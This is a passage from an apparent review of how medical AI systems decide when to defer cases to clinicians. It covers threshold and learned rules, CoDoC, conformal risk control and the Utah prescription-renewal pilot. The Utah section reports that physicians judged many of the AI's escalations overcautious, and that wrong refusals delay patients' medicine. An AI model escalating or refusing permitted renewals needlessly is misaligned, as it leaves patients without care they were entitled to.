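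The table shows how often the model's first choice matched the specialist's. The second and third rows are calculated from the published results for the top quarter, the top half and all visits.

| Visits, ranked by confidence | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 96% | 99% |
| Second quarter | 84% | 91% |
| Bottom half | 50% | 55% |
| All visits | 70% | 75% |

The headline figure of 95% agreement on the most confident half of visits applies only to centre B. At centre A, agreement was 90% on the most confident half and 84% on the second most confident quarter. A clinic considering raising coverage from a quarter to a half should look at the 84%, because it covers the visits the clinic would be adding.

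Deferring more cases brings smaller and smaller gains. In 100 visits at centre A, deferring the less confident half would remove 25 of the 30 disagreements, and deferring another 25 visits would remove only four more. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that Chow proved this for the best possible rule. Under that rule, the rate at which further deferrals remove errors equals the chance of error at the cut-off, which falls as the cut-off becomes stricter.

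Agreement with a specialist doesn't prove that a treatment is right. Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge that local prescriptions also reflect which drugs are available and affordable. The model could also see earlier prescriptions. For children at centre A who took several drugs, one of its three suggestions matched the prescription at 31% of first visits and 73% of third visits. The confident cases may therefore include many children whose treatment was just continued from an earlier visit.

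A deferral rule can also miss most of a model's errors even when most of its deferrals are justified. In the ambulance calls from the section on missing information, the small model that Ge and colleagues trained chose to wait at 17% of its decision points. Its diagnosis would have been wrong at 83% of the points where it waited, compared with 78% for GPT-6 Sol and 68% for Claude Opus 5. But the same results imply that the small model waited at only about a third of all the points where its diagnosis would have been wrong. A clinic needs to know both what share of a rule's deferrals were necessary and what share of the model's errors the rule catches.

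### Taking the clinician's accuracy into account

Chow's rule gives every deferral the same cost. In a clinic, the cost depends on the clinician, who may also be wrong. Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right about a case and $q$ the clinician's. Let $C$ be the cost of an error and $R$ the cost of a review, including the clinician's time and any harm from delay. If the model decides, the expected cost is $(1-p)C$. If the clinician decides, it is $(1-q)C + R$. The model should therefore decide when

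$$(1-p)\,C < (1-q)\,C + R, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > q - \frac{R}{C}.$$

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the version without a review cost and note that such a cost is easy to add.

Suppose the clinic would accept one extra error to avoid 50 reviews, which makes a review 2% as bad as an error. If clinicians are right 85% of the time, the threshold is 85% − 2% = 83%. On harder cases, where clinicians are right 60% of the time, it is 58%.

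It may seem strange to demand less of the model on harder cases, but a single threshold of 83% would lead to worse decisions there. Take 100 hard cases on which the model is right 70% of the time. The clinic would defer them all, and its clinicians would make 40 errors where the model would have made 30. (If both error rates are unacceptable, the patients may need another test or a specialist, which the formula leaves out.)

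The formula also treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose a model is 90% confident that each of two patients has a viral infection. For the first patient, it assigns the remaining 10% to another minor illness. For the second, it assigns 9% to that illness and 1% to meningitis, and missing meningitis is 100 times as harmful as confusing the minor illnesses. If confusing them counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm of accepting the diagnosis is 0.10 for the first patient and 1.09 for the second. Suppose also that a clinician would be wrong about minor illnesses 15% of the time and would miss half of the meningitis cases, and that the burden of a review counts as 0.02. The expected harm of deferring, including the review, would then be 0.17 for the first patient and about 0.67 for the second. The model should therefore keep the first case and refer the second to the clinician, although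 its confidence is the same for both.

### When confidence runs ten points too high

If a model's stated confidence is always 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy, it will be right only 73% of the time when it states 83% confidence. A rule that passes cases to a clinician only when confidence is below 83% will therefore leave some of these cases to the model.

Overconfidence does harm in cases where the model's stated confidence is between 83% and 93%, because its true accuracy there is between 73% and 83%. If 100 such cases are spread evenly over that range, the model will make about 22 errors. Clinicians would have made 15, and the burden of their reviews is equivalent to two more, so the clinic's net loss is equivalent to five errors. Overconfidence does no harm above 93%, because the model's true accuracy is still above the threshold.

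The clinic could correct a constant gap by raising the threshold to 93%, but real gaps are often uneven. At centre A in Uganda, the published figures imply that the model agreed with the specialist on about 92% of visits when its confidence was 90–95%, but on only about 75% when its confidence was 85–90%. A clinic with a threshold of 85% would have accepted the visits in both ranges.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In a clinic, each diagnosis would then need its own threshold and enough past cases to set it.

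### Learning to defer

A clinic rarely knows a clinician's chance of being right about a particular patient. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning it from past cases, an approach they called learning to defer. Their example is a model that is bad at recognising melanoma without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

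In training, each case counts the error of whoever decides it:

$$\text{total loss} = \sum_i \Bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell_i^{\text{model}} + s_i\,\ell_i^{\text{clinician}}\Bigr]$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the rule defers case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and each $\ell_i$ is the loss from the model's or the clinician's answer. Madras and colleagues prove that if the clinician's loss is the same on every case, their method is equivalent to adding a fixed penalty for each deferral, as Chow did. Their method can therefore improve on Chow's only when clinicians are better at some cases than others.

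Mozannar and Sontag found a practical way to train such a rule by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the model for the right diagnosis, and for "defer" on every case that the clinician got right. They prove that the best solution to this problem follows the formula above with the review cost left out. The method requires a record of what the clinician decided in every training case.

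They also explain why it can be better to train the model and the rule together. Suppose clinicians are good at diagnosing one group of patients and poor at another. A simple model trained on everyone may do badly on both groups, whereas one trained with the rule can specialise in the second group because the rule passes the first to clinicians. A clinic that buys access to a commercial language model usually can't retrain the model, so the clinic could train only the rule.

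Both papers relied partly on simulated decision-makers. Madras and colleagues explain that records of real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in their work on chest X-rays.

### CoDoC in breast cancer screening

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is the main medical example that uses real clinicians' decisions. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. Google funded the work and employed most of the team.

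CoDoC does not change the diagnostic model. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. Because few patients with cancer share any given score, it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. It then defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better, based on how much weight the clinic chooses to give missed cancers and false alarms.

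The researchers set the rule for British breast screening using 60,755 past cases, 1,198 of them cancers. They tested it on 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of these women within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared | Human reads per woman |
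|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

CoDoC's headline result was 25% fewer false positives than two readers, with as many cancers detected and clinicians' workload reduced by 66%. The table implies a slightly smaller reduction in false positives of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer. That is still about 200 fewer false positives in the test group.

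The AI model alone did worse than the two readers on both measures, but the combination did better than either. The model and the readers must have made some of their mistakes on different women. A model can therefore be worth using for some cases even if clinicians are more accurate overall.

Dvijotham and colleagues also state that CoDoC was more accurate than two readers when it deferred to a single reader, who had only 15% of the usual workload. The last row doesn't support this. CoDoC raised slightly fewer false alarms than the two readers, but it detected 64.4% of cancers compared with their 67.6%, or about 13 fewer cancers in the test group.

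CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. The AI model raised more false alarms than the reader in this group, and its scores evidently partly reflected that weakness. Deferral closed much of the gap, but CoDoC still didn't do better than the reader for these women.

These results all come from simulations on old records. Readers had examined every mammogram during normal screening, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had not passed some of them to readers. In live use, readers would see only the deferred cases and might read them differently (see the next section). Screening also involves only one yes-or-no question and one score, whereas a language model that considers hundreds of diagnoses would need records of clinicians' decisions on all of them.

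### When no deferral rule can help

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. They used X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half to set the rules and half to test them. For three of the systems, CoDoC increased the share of healthy people correctly cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but required one human reading for every three or four people. It did not improve results for the two most accurate systems.

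To find out whether a better rule would have worked, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate bands of scores for deferral and chose the bands using the test cases themselves. This is not a fair test, but it shows the most that any rule based on the model's score could achieve. For the two best systems, that maximum was very close to the AI's performance alone.

A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system. If a rule fitted to the known answers barely beats the model alone, a rule chosen without those answers won't do any better.

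### Learned rules for clinical text

Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, trained a deferral rule for clinical text that passes cases from a small classifier to a language model, GPT-5-nano, instead of to a clinician. The rule uses 18 features, such as the classifier's uncertainty, the length of the text and the presence of words like "discontinued". In one task, recognising sentences that reported a harmful drug reaction, the language model was worse than the classifier overall but missed fewer reactions.

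The published accuracies for 500 sentences imply 26 errors for the classifier alone, 23 with a fixed confidence threshold and 21 with the learned rule. The researchers conclude from this and a second task that a learned rule is more effective than a threshold, but on this task the two differ by only two errors. The features that most influenced the learned rule were measures of the classifier's uncertainty, so the rule may work much like a threshold.

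The second task was to classify treatment outcomes in hospital notes. The learned rule made four errors on 279 test cases, but the researchers had kept only the cases on which two other language models agreed, which probably removed many of the difficult ones.

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fanconi and van der Schaar in which passing cases to a larger model based on confidence did not improve cost-efficiency on medical questions.

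### Rules with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that worked on past patients may have done so partly by luck. Some rules allow for this and come with a guarantee.

One approach is conformal prediction, which Machcha and colleagues used to list plausible answers to altered exam questions. Suppose a clinic has 99 past cases and records the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis in each. If a new patient comes from the same population, the probability of that patient's right diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is not among the ten lowest. If the model lists every diagnosis whose probability is at least the tenth lowest of the original 99, the list will therefore include the right one 90% of the time. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) notes that such guarantees apply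 to any model, as long as the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

If a clinic lets the model decide whenever the list contains only one diagnosis, the error rate in those cases could be higher than 10%, because the 90% applies to all patients together. For example, if 40 patients in 100 have a list of one, all ten wrong lists could be among them, and the model would be wrong in 25% of the cases it decides.

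Risk control sets a limit on accepted-case error directly. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe the procedure. For each possible threshold, the clinic counts the past cases above it, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were as high as the limit, $\alpha$. The threshold passes if

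$$P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le k\bigr) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk of a false assurance that the clinic will accept. Of the thresholds that pass, the clinic uses the one with the highest coverage.

With a limit of 5% and a $\delta$ of 5%, a threshold needs 59 accepted cases with no errors, 93 with one error or 208 with five. If the clinic tries ten thresholds, one of them could pass by chance, so it has to divide $\delta$ by ten, which raises the minimum from 59 cases to 104. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is uncalibrated or a poor guide to its errors, though in the second case the rule will accept fewer cases.

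### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average patient in a population like the one that supplied the past cases. Suppose the model is wrong about 2% of typical patients and 17% of atypical ones, and that 80% of the accepted cases are typical. The overall error rate is 5%, which meets the limit, but the rate for atypical patients is more than three times as high. If atypical patients became more common, the overall rate would rise above the limit.

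Salem and colleagues tested this problem with three small language models on general-knowledge and science questions. When they changed the mix of question groups, the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group removed these violations for two of the models on one collection of questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

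A model can also satisfy any error limit by deferring almost every case. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore also set a minimum coverage, the share of cases the model must answer itself. Their method either certifies that a threshold meets both requirements when the mix of cases changes, or refuses to certify any threshold. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a threshold in 583 when given the exact change in the mix, but in only eight when it had to estimate the change. None of these certificates was wrong. The method refused to certify a threshold when the test moved from a standard set of reading questions to questions about news articles.

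A clinic whose patients differ from those in its records would usually have to estimate the change. Collecting new confirmed diagnoses may be more practical than trying to extend an old guarantee. The number of diagnoses needed rises steeply when the clinic's requirements are close to the limit of what the model can do. In the theory and simulations of Liu and colleagues, halving the margin between the two required about four times as many labelled cases.

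### When every answer is the same and wrong

Some systems treat agreement among several answers as a sign that a case is safe to decide. If three models were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about one case in 1,000. If they had all learned the same mistakes, all three would be wrong about one case in ten.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured this problem with repeated answers from a single model, Qwen3-8B. Their system asks the model each question eight times. If the answers differ, it retrieves medical texts and asks again, until all eight agree or it has run eight rounds. On MedQA, the first eight answers were identical for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder question set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

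Agreement in the first round was still useful across all the MedQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence. Agreement at the end was close to chance, at 0.51, because the system keeps asking until the answers agree and its prompts encourage the model to converge. A clinic that uses such a system should therefore record how the answers changed from round to round.

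The researchers also tested a way to catch errors in unanimous answers. They had the system search for evidence against the shared answer, then ask the model again with that evidence included. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. The check therefore left at least 73% of the wrong unanimous answers unchanged in each set.

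Wang and colleagues then combined this check with a measure of how well the eight explanations supported one another, and applied risk control to the result. With an error limit of 15%, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about a third of all MedQA questions. Its observed error was 9%. With more questions for setting the threshold, it could meet a limit of 10%, but answered only 22% of the unanimous questions. Few clinics would accept either limit for diagnoses that no clinician checks. When the researchers tried to set a single threshold using pooled questions from two collections, no threshold met any of the error limits they tried, because the collections had different error rates.

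The study tested two other models in the same way, but separately, so it doesn't show whether agreement between different models would be more reliable. That depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which a clinic could measure on its own cases.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What the clinic needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Past cases with confirmed diagnoses | The model is overconfident near the threshold, or clinicians are worse than the model on the deferred cases |
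| Learned rule | The same, plus a clinician's own decision on each case | There are too few errors to learn from, or the clinicians' performance changes |
| Guaranteed error limit | Past cases from the same mix of patients, often hundreds for each group | The mix changes, one group has far more errors than the average, or the model defers nearly everything |

A clinic can combine these designs, for example by testing a learned rule against an error limit before using it.

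There is little evidence that a more sophisticated rule is much better than a well-chosen threshold. When Dvijotham and colleagues had plenty of past cases, CoDoC's results were nearly identical to those of a simpler method that searched for the best thresholds. CoDoC did better only with a small set of American mammograms, and that test set included only about 30 cancers.

Both of those methods used the clinicians' decisions, and that information may matter more than the form of the rule. Most clinics don't have it, because their records rarely show what a clinician would have decided without help. A clinic could collect it by having clinicians diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the model's answer, then confirming the diagnoses later. The sample would need to include patients about whom the model is confident, so that the clinic can learn whether its clinicians would have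 caught the model's most confident mistakes.

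## What tests of deferral leave unmeasured

Most tests of deferral rules use records from a time when clinicians saw every patient, as the simulations of CoDoC did. Once a rule is in use, there may be no clinician to notice when the model is confident and wrong. The clinicians' work also changes, so their accuracy may differ from what the records show. Two American services have published results from real patients, but a physician was still involved in every decision.

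### Confident advice at a virtual clinic

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, runs a virtual clinic with K Health, the company that built the clinic's AI. Patients answer about 25 questions in a chat and then have a video visit with a physician. The AI is a set of conventional machine-learning models with added rules, not a language model. It suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals based on the patient's answers and records. It withholds these suggestions when its confidence is too low.

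*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues) compared the AI's advice with the physicians' final decisions in 461 visits from the summer of 2024. Experienced physicians reviewed the visits and rated both the advice and the decisions.

| Rating | AI advice | Physicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
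| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI did well, but on a favourable selection of visits. Adults with acute symptoms made 1,023 visits to the clinic during the study. Zeltzer and colleagues kept only visits for five kinds of symptom, such as respiratory and urinary ones, for which an earlier analysis had found the AI accurate. They also left out 133 visits in which the AI withheld its advice, about a fifth of the visits with complete records.

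Leaving out those 133 visits makes sense for judging the advice physicians could see, but the study therefore doesn't test the deferral rule. The AI's advice on those visits might have been poor, in which case withholding it protected patients, or it might have been as good as the rest. Reviewers could find out by rating the advice the AI would have given. They could also rate the physicians' decisions on the same visits to learn how well physicians handle the cases the AI leaves to them.

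The AI's "confidence" also refers only to whether the patient needs an emergency department. The system withholds its advice when it estimates a middling probability of that need, so a patient with a low estimated probability counts as a confident case even if the diagnosis is doubtful. Most missed emergencies will be confident cases, because the AI misses them by estimating that the patient doesn't need emergency care. In one visit, it overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who had a cough at night and trouble breathing when lying down.

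About one in seven of the AI's confident recommendations was inadequate or potentially harmful. A physician saw every patient and could correct the mistake, but often didn't. In the published cross-tabulation, the AI's advice was potentially harmful in the equivalent of 13 visits, and in about eight of those the physician's decision was potentially harmful too. (These are weighted estimates, because the reviewers examined all 199 visits on which the AI and the physician differed but only 85 of the 262 on which they agreed.)

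Nobody knows whether the physicians read the AI's advice, which they had to scroll down to see. Cedars-Sinai's press release *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) quotes one of the senior researchers calling this the study's "major uncertainty". If the physicians did not read the advice, the study compares an AI with unaided physicians. If they did, some of their good decisions may have come from the AI, and they also rejected some good advice. Logging who scrolled down would have settled the question with little effort.

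The ratings also have weaknesses. The reviewers could tell the AI's recommendations from the physicians' because the formats differed. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the reviewing. Nobody followed up the patients to see whether they recovered, so "optimal" means only that the reviewers approved of the decision. The clinic could check its records, and those of nearby hospitals, for patients who came back or needed emergency care within two weeks. That would catch some of the serious errors that the AI, the physician and the reviewers all missed.

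### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot in Utah is meant to remove the clinician from most decisions. In January 2026, the state waived some of its rules so that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, most of them for long-term conditions. The AI checks the patient's identity and a national record of dispensed drugs, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal or refers the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

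The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has three stages. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has gone. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Most of the evidence that the later stages are safe therefore has to come from the early ones.

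TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they amount to:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 found it overcautious |

The report omits the number of real cases behind these percentages, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small. The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

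Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure: 97% of the renewals were approved by at least one of two physicians, with the second reviewing a case when the first wanted more information. The 655 renewals that the first physician approved did not get the same second review. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the score but cannot lower it, as the section on real patients explained.

The second physicians overruled the first about two times in three. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, presents it as encouraging that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that the AI's recommendations are within the normal range of opinion, but also that one physician's approval is a weak reference standard, since another physician might well have wanted a blood test.

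Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, because physicians thought so many of its escalations were overcautious. Whether this is safe depends on whether the AI can distinguish the unnecessary escalations from the others. If it can't, and the company makes it approve half of the 280 requests it now escalates, about 97 of those 140 extra renewals would be requests that a physician thought it was right to escalate. Before changing the threshold, Doctronic could use its existing cases to check how many such requests the new setting would approve.

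### Information that neither the AI nor the reviewer has

The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to collect a fact, the physician didn't have it either, so the two could agree and both be wrong.

A patient on the diuretic chlorthalidone may feel well even though their potassium has fallen to a dangerous level. With no recent blood test to show this, the AI finds a valid prescription and no complaints, so it recommends a renewal. Unless the physician orders a test, the case counts as agreement between the physician and the AI.

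In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says the pharmacy record can lack laboratory results, new diagnoses, and notes that a doctor has stopped the drug or changed the dose. It concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly covers. Its main defence is that clinicians often have no better information in ordinary practice. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little review.

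That is a good argument against comparing the AI with an ideal doctor who reads everything. It would be stronger if anyone had measured how often ordinary renewals in Utah are wrong. The state could have the same reviewers examine a random sample of ordinary renewals alongside the AI's, with the same information for each and without knowing which came from the AI.

The office also argues that the pilot leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memo proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone and up-to-date laboratory results for those on three drugs that prevent blood clots. The original list evidently included some drugs for which test results matter. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. These corrections are sensible, but they came from doctors' and pharmacists' criticism of the list, not from the agreement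 rates.

The memo recommends inviting patients to share their full health records or have a free video appointment, while letting them decline both. This would allow a useful test in which a physician decides on a renewal from the AI's information alone, then decides again after reading the full record. The share of decisions that changed would estimate what the agreement rate misses. Patients who share their records may differ from those who refuse, so the state would also need to telephone some of those who refuse and offer them a blood test.

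Agreement may also be high because physicians tend to accept a recommendation that is already in front of them. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, raises this concern about the pilot and calls the tendency automation bias. To measure it, the reviewers could judge a random half of the requests before seeing what the AI recommended. If they approved fewer renewals in that half, the difference would be the effect of seeing the recommendation.

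About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident, and that disagreements between the AI and its supervising clinicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. This is mildly reassuring about the pilot as it was then running, but it is poor evidence about the AI alone, because a physician had approved every renewal before a patient received it. Patients harmed by a renewed drug may also not connect the harm to the renewal, or may report it to their own doctor instead.

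### What 250 cases without a serious error can prove

Suppose the reviewers find no serious error in the first 250 cases. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the rate $p$ at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors:

$$(1-p)^{250} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx 1.2\%$$

The real rate may be much lower, but 250 clean cases can't rule out 1.2%. In 10,000 renewals, that would be 120 serious errors.

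Even this limit is too optimistic, because the pilot's 250 patients include those whose requests the AI escalates. If it recommends renewal for 72% of them and each patient makes one request, only 180 cases test its renewals, and the limit rises to 1.7%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share $s$, the limit has to be divided by $s$. For example, if half of the errors depend on facts that nobody collected, and reviewers catch only the other half, the limit for 180 renewals is 3.3%. The state could not learn $s$ by reviewing more cases in the same way. It would need full records, blood tests or follow-up calls for at least some patients.

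The office acknowledges that nobody knows what kind of patient chooses to use the system. People who try an AI service in its first months might be younger and healthier than those who use it once it is routine. If so, a clean record among them would be little evidence that the system is safe for a frail patient on eight drugs.

If the second stage follows the contract and reviewers find no serious errors in 1,250 cases, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, again assuming that they notice everything. But in that stage they review prescriptions only after they have gone out, so an error would reach the patient first. Fierce Healthcare says instead that reviewers check a 10% sample of cases in the second stage. If so, they would have seen only about 350 patients by the end of that stage, and the limit would be 0.9%.

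The contract lists the agreement rate among its benchmarks but gives no level that it has to reach. A limit on serious errors, fixed in advance, would be a better condition for moving to the next stage. (How many cases each limit requires is a matter for the next section.)

### The dispute over the pilot

In April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it began. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, because a physician may need to adjust the dose or may notice that a drug is no longer working. State officials refused, noting in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal.

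The officials' answer is a fair reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't help decide whether the pilot should go on to the second, where patients would get their drugs before a physician looked at the case. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

The American College of Physicians goes further, arguing in its letter to the board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It asks for independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or affects some groups of patients worse than others. These are the right things to measure, and the published percentages don't fully cover any of them. Doctronic's earlier evidence was also mostly about agreement. In its proposal to the state, the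 company cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the clinicians chose the same treatment plan 99.2% of the time. But choosing a new treatment for an acute illness is a different task from renewing an existing one.

Wrong refusals are easy to neglect because they look cautious. A patient whose request the AI escalates may wait for a physician, give up, or run out of medicine. The office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The state should therefore record whether escalated patients got their medicine and how long it took, as well as whether a physician thought the escalation was justified.

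*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, raises a different concern. Doctors use the end of a prescription as a reason to bring a patient in, and may then find something unrelated to the drug. Even if an AI renews the prescription correctly, the patient may miss a visit at which a doctor would have found diabetes. Reviewing individual renewals cannot detect this. Utah would have to compare how often similar patients, with and without the service, see a clinician and receive new diagnoses over the following year.

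Mello's commentary in March also criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the results. The state has since published some results, commissioned outside reviewers and expanded the programme. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported in October that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, lists acne care and physical therapy after childbirth among the uses.

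*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the acne pilot, in which an AI made by Nolla Health writes a patient's first prescription under three stages of physician review. A first prescription depends on a new diagnosis, while a renewal mostly relies on one a clinician has already made. If the physicians again judge each case only from what the AI has collected, they will find a wrong diagnosis harder to notice than an unsuitable renewal.

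### How deferral changes clinicians' work

When a model passes a case on, a clinician examines it and may catch an error, but a test on old records assumes that the clinician will do as well as before.

The records do account for the difficulty of the cases, because they contain the decision a clinician made on each one. But disease would probably be more common among deferred cases than among all cases, and that can change how often people miss it. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists who see a higher share of cancers might therefore miss fewer of them, and perhaps raise more false alarms.

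Other changes are more likely to do harm. Suppose a clinician sees 70 straightforward patients for seven minutes each and 30 difficult patients for 17 minutes each, a total of 1,000 minutes. If a model takes over the straightforward patients, it would save 49% of the clinician's time. A manager may expect it to save 70%, because it handles 70% of the patients, but that would leave only 300 minutes for the difficult patients, or ten minutes each instead of 17.

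A small decline in clinicians' accuracy can cancel the benefit of deferral altogether. Imagine 1,000 patients under these conditions:

| | Present care | Deferral, as simulated | Deferral, if clinicians do slightly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among 700 easier patients | 35 (clinicians) | 28 (model) | 28 (model) |
| Errors among 300 deferred patients | 60 (clinicians) | 60 (clinicians) | 67 (clinicians) |
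| Total errors | 95 | 88 | 95 |

In the last column, the clinicians' error rate on the deferred patients rises from 20% to 22.3%. A change of that size could easily happen in a hurried clinic, and a simulation on old records would never show it.

Clinicians who see only difficult patients might also lose some of their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Trainees would have fewer easy cases to learn from. These effects would take months or years to appear, so even a careful test in the first weeks would miss them.

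To measure how a model changes clinicians' error rate on deferred patients, a clinic needs that rate in live use, with the diagnoses confirmed later, and the rate on the same kinds of patients before it adopted the model. Without the earlier rate, it could not tell whether a 22% error rate was worse than before or normal for such difficult patients. It should also record the time spent on each patient.

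### What to tell the clinician about a deferred case

A clinician who receives a deferred case may know that the model deferred it, and may see the model's prediction. In 2022, Bondi and colleagues published an experiment on whether this information helps. The participants were not clinicians and judged wildlife photographs, but the deferral system worked the same way as a medical one. The researchers varied whether people were told that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

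A plausible reason is that a model defers the cases on which its answer is least reliable, so showing the answer gives people a poor suggestion when they are unsure themselves. Knowing only that the case is difficult may make them look more carefully.

The virtual clinic at Cedars-Sinai uses a similar design. When its AI is unsure whether a patient needs emergency care, the physician sees only a suggestion to consider it. Zeltzer and colleagues left those visits out of their analysis, so their study can't show whether the design works for physicians.

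In experiments with 223 physicians, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in 2026, incorrect AI classifications swayed the physicians' own judgements. This matters for any system that shows the model's diagnosis next to a deferred case. A simulation that uses clinicians' past, unaided decisions leaves this influence out.

One possible remedy is to have clinicians judge in each case whether the AI is likely to be right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tested this in Japan in 2024 with 20 physicians, who each read 20 case histories along with ten diagnoses suggested by an AI. Half of the physicians also had to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list, and they were right 61.5% of the time. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other physicians, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

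The study had so few physicians that it could have missed a moderate benefit. But the result is unsurprising, because doctors' confidence is only weakly related to the accuracy of their own diagnoses. Controlling what clinicians see is probably safer than relying on them to discount bad advice.

A hospital could compare the options by randomly choosing, for each of its own deferred cases, whether the clinician sees the case alone, with a note that the model deferred it, or with both the note and the model's answer. The option that works best for reviewing conservation photographs may not work best for patients. For instance, a model's answer might remind a physician of a rare disease. The hospital should count the cases in which the answer helped as well as those in which a wrong answer misled the physician.

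### Patients for whom deferral makes things worse

A deferral rule can lower the average error rate while raising it for some patients. In 2021, Jones and colleagues showed this on five image and text datasets, using models that abstain when their confidence is low. Abstaining often widened accuracy gaps between groups, and for some groups, accuracy on the remaining answers fell as the model abstained more.

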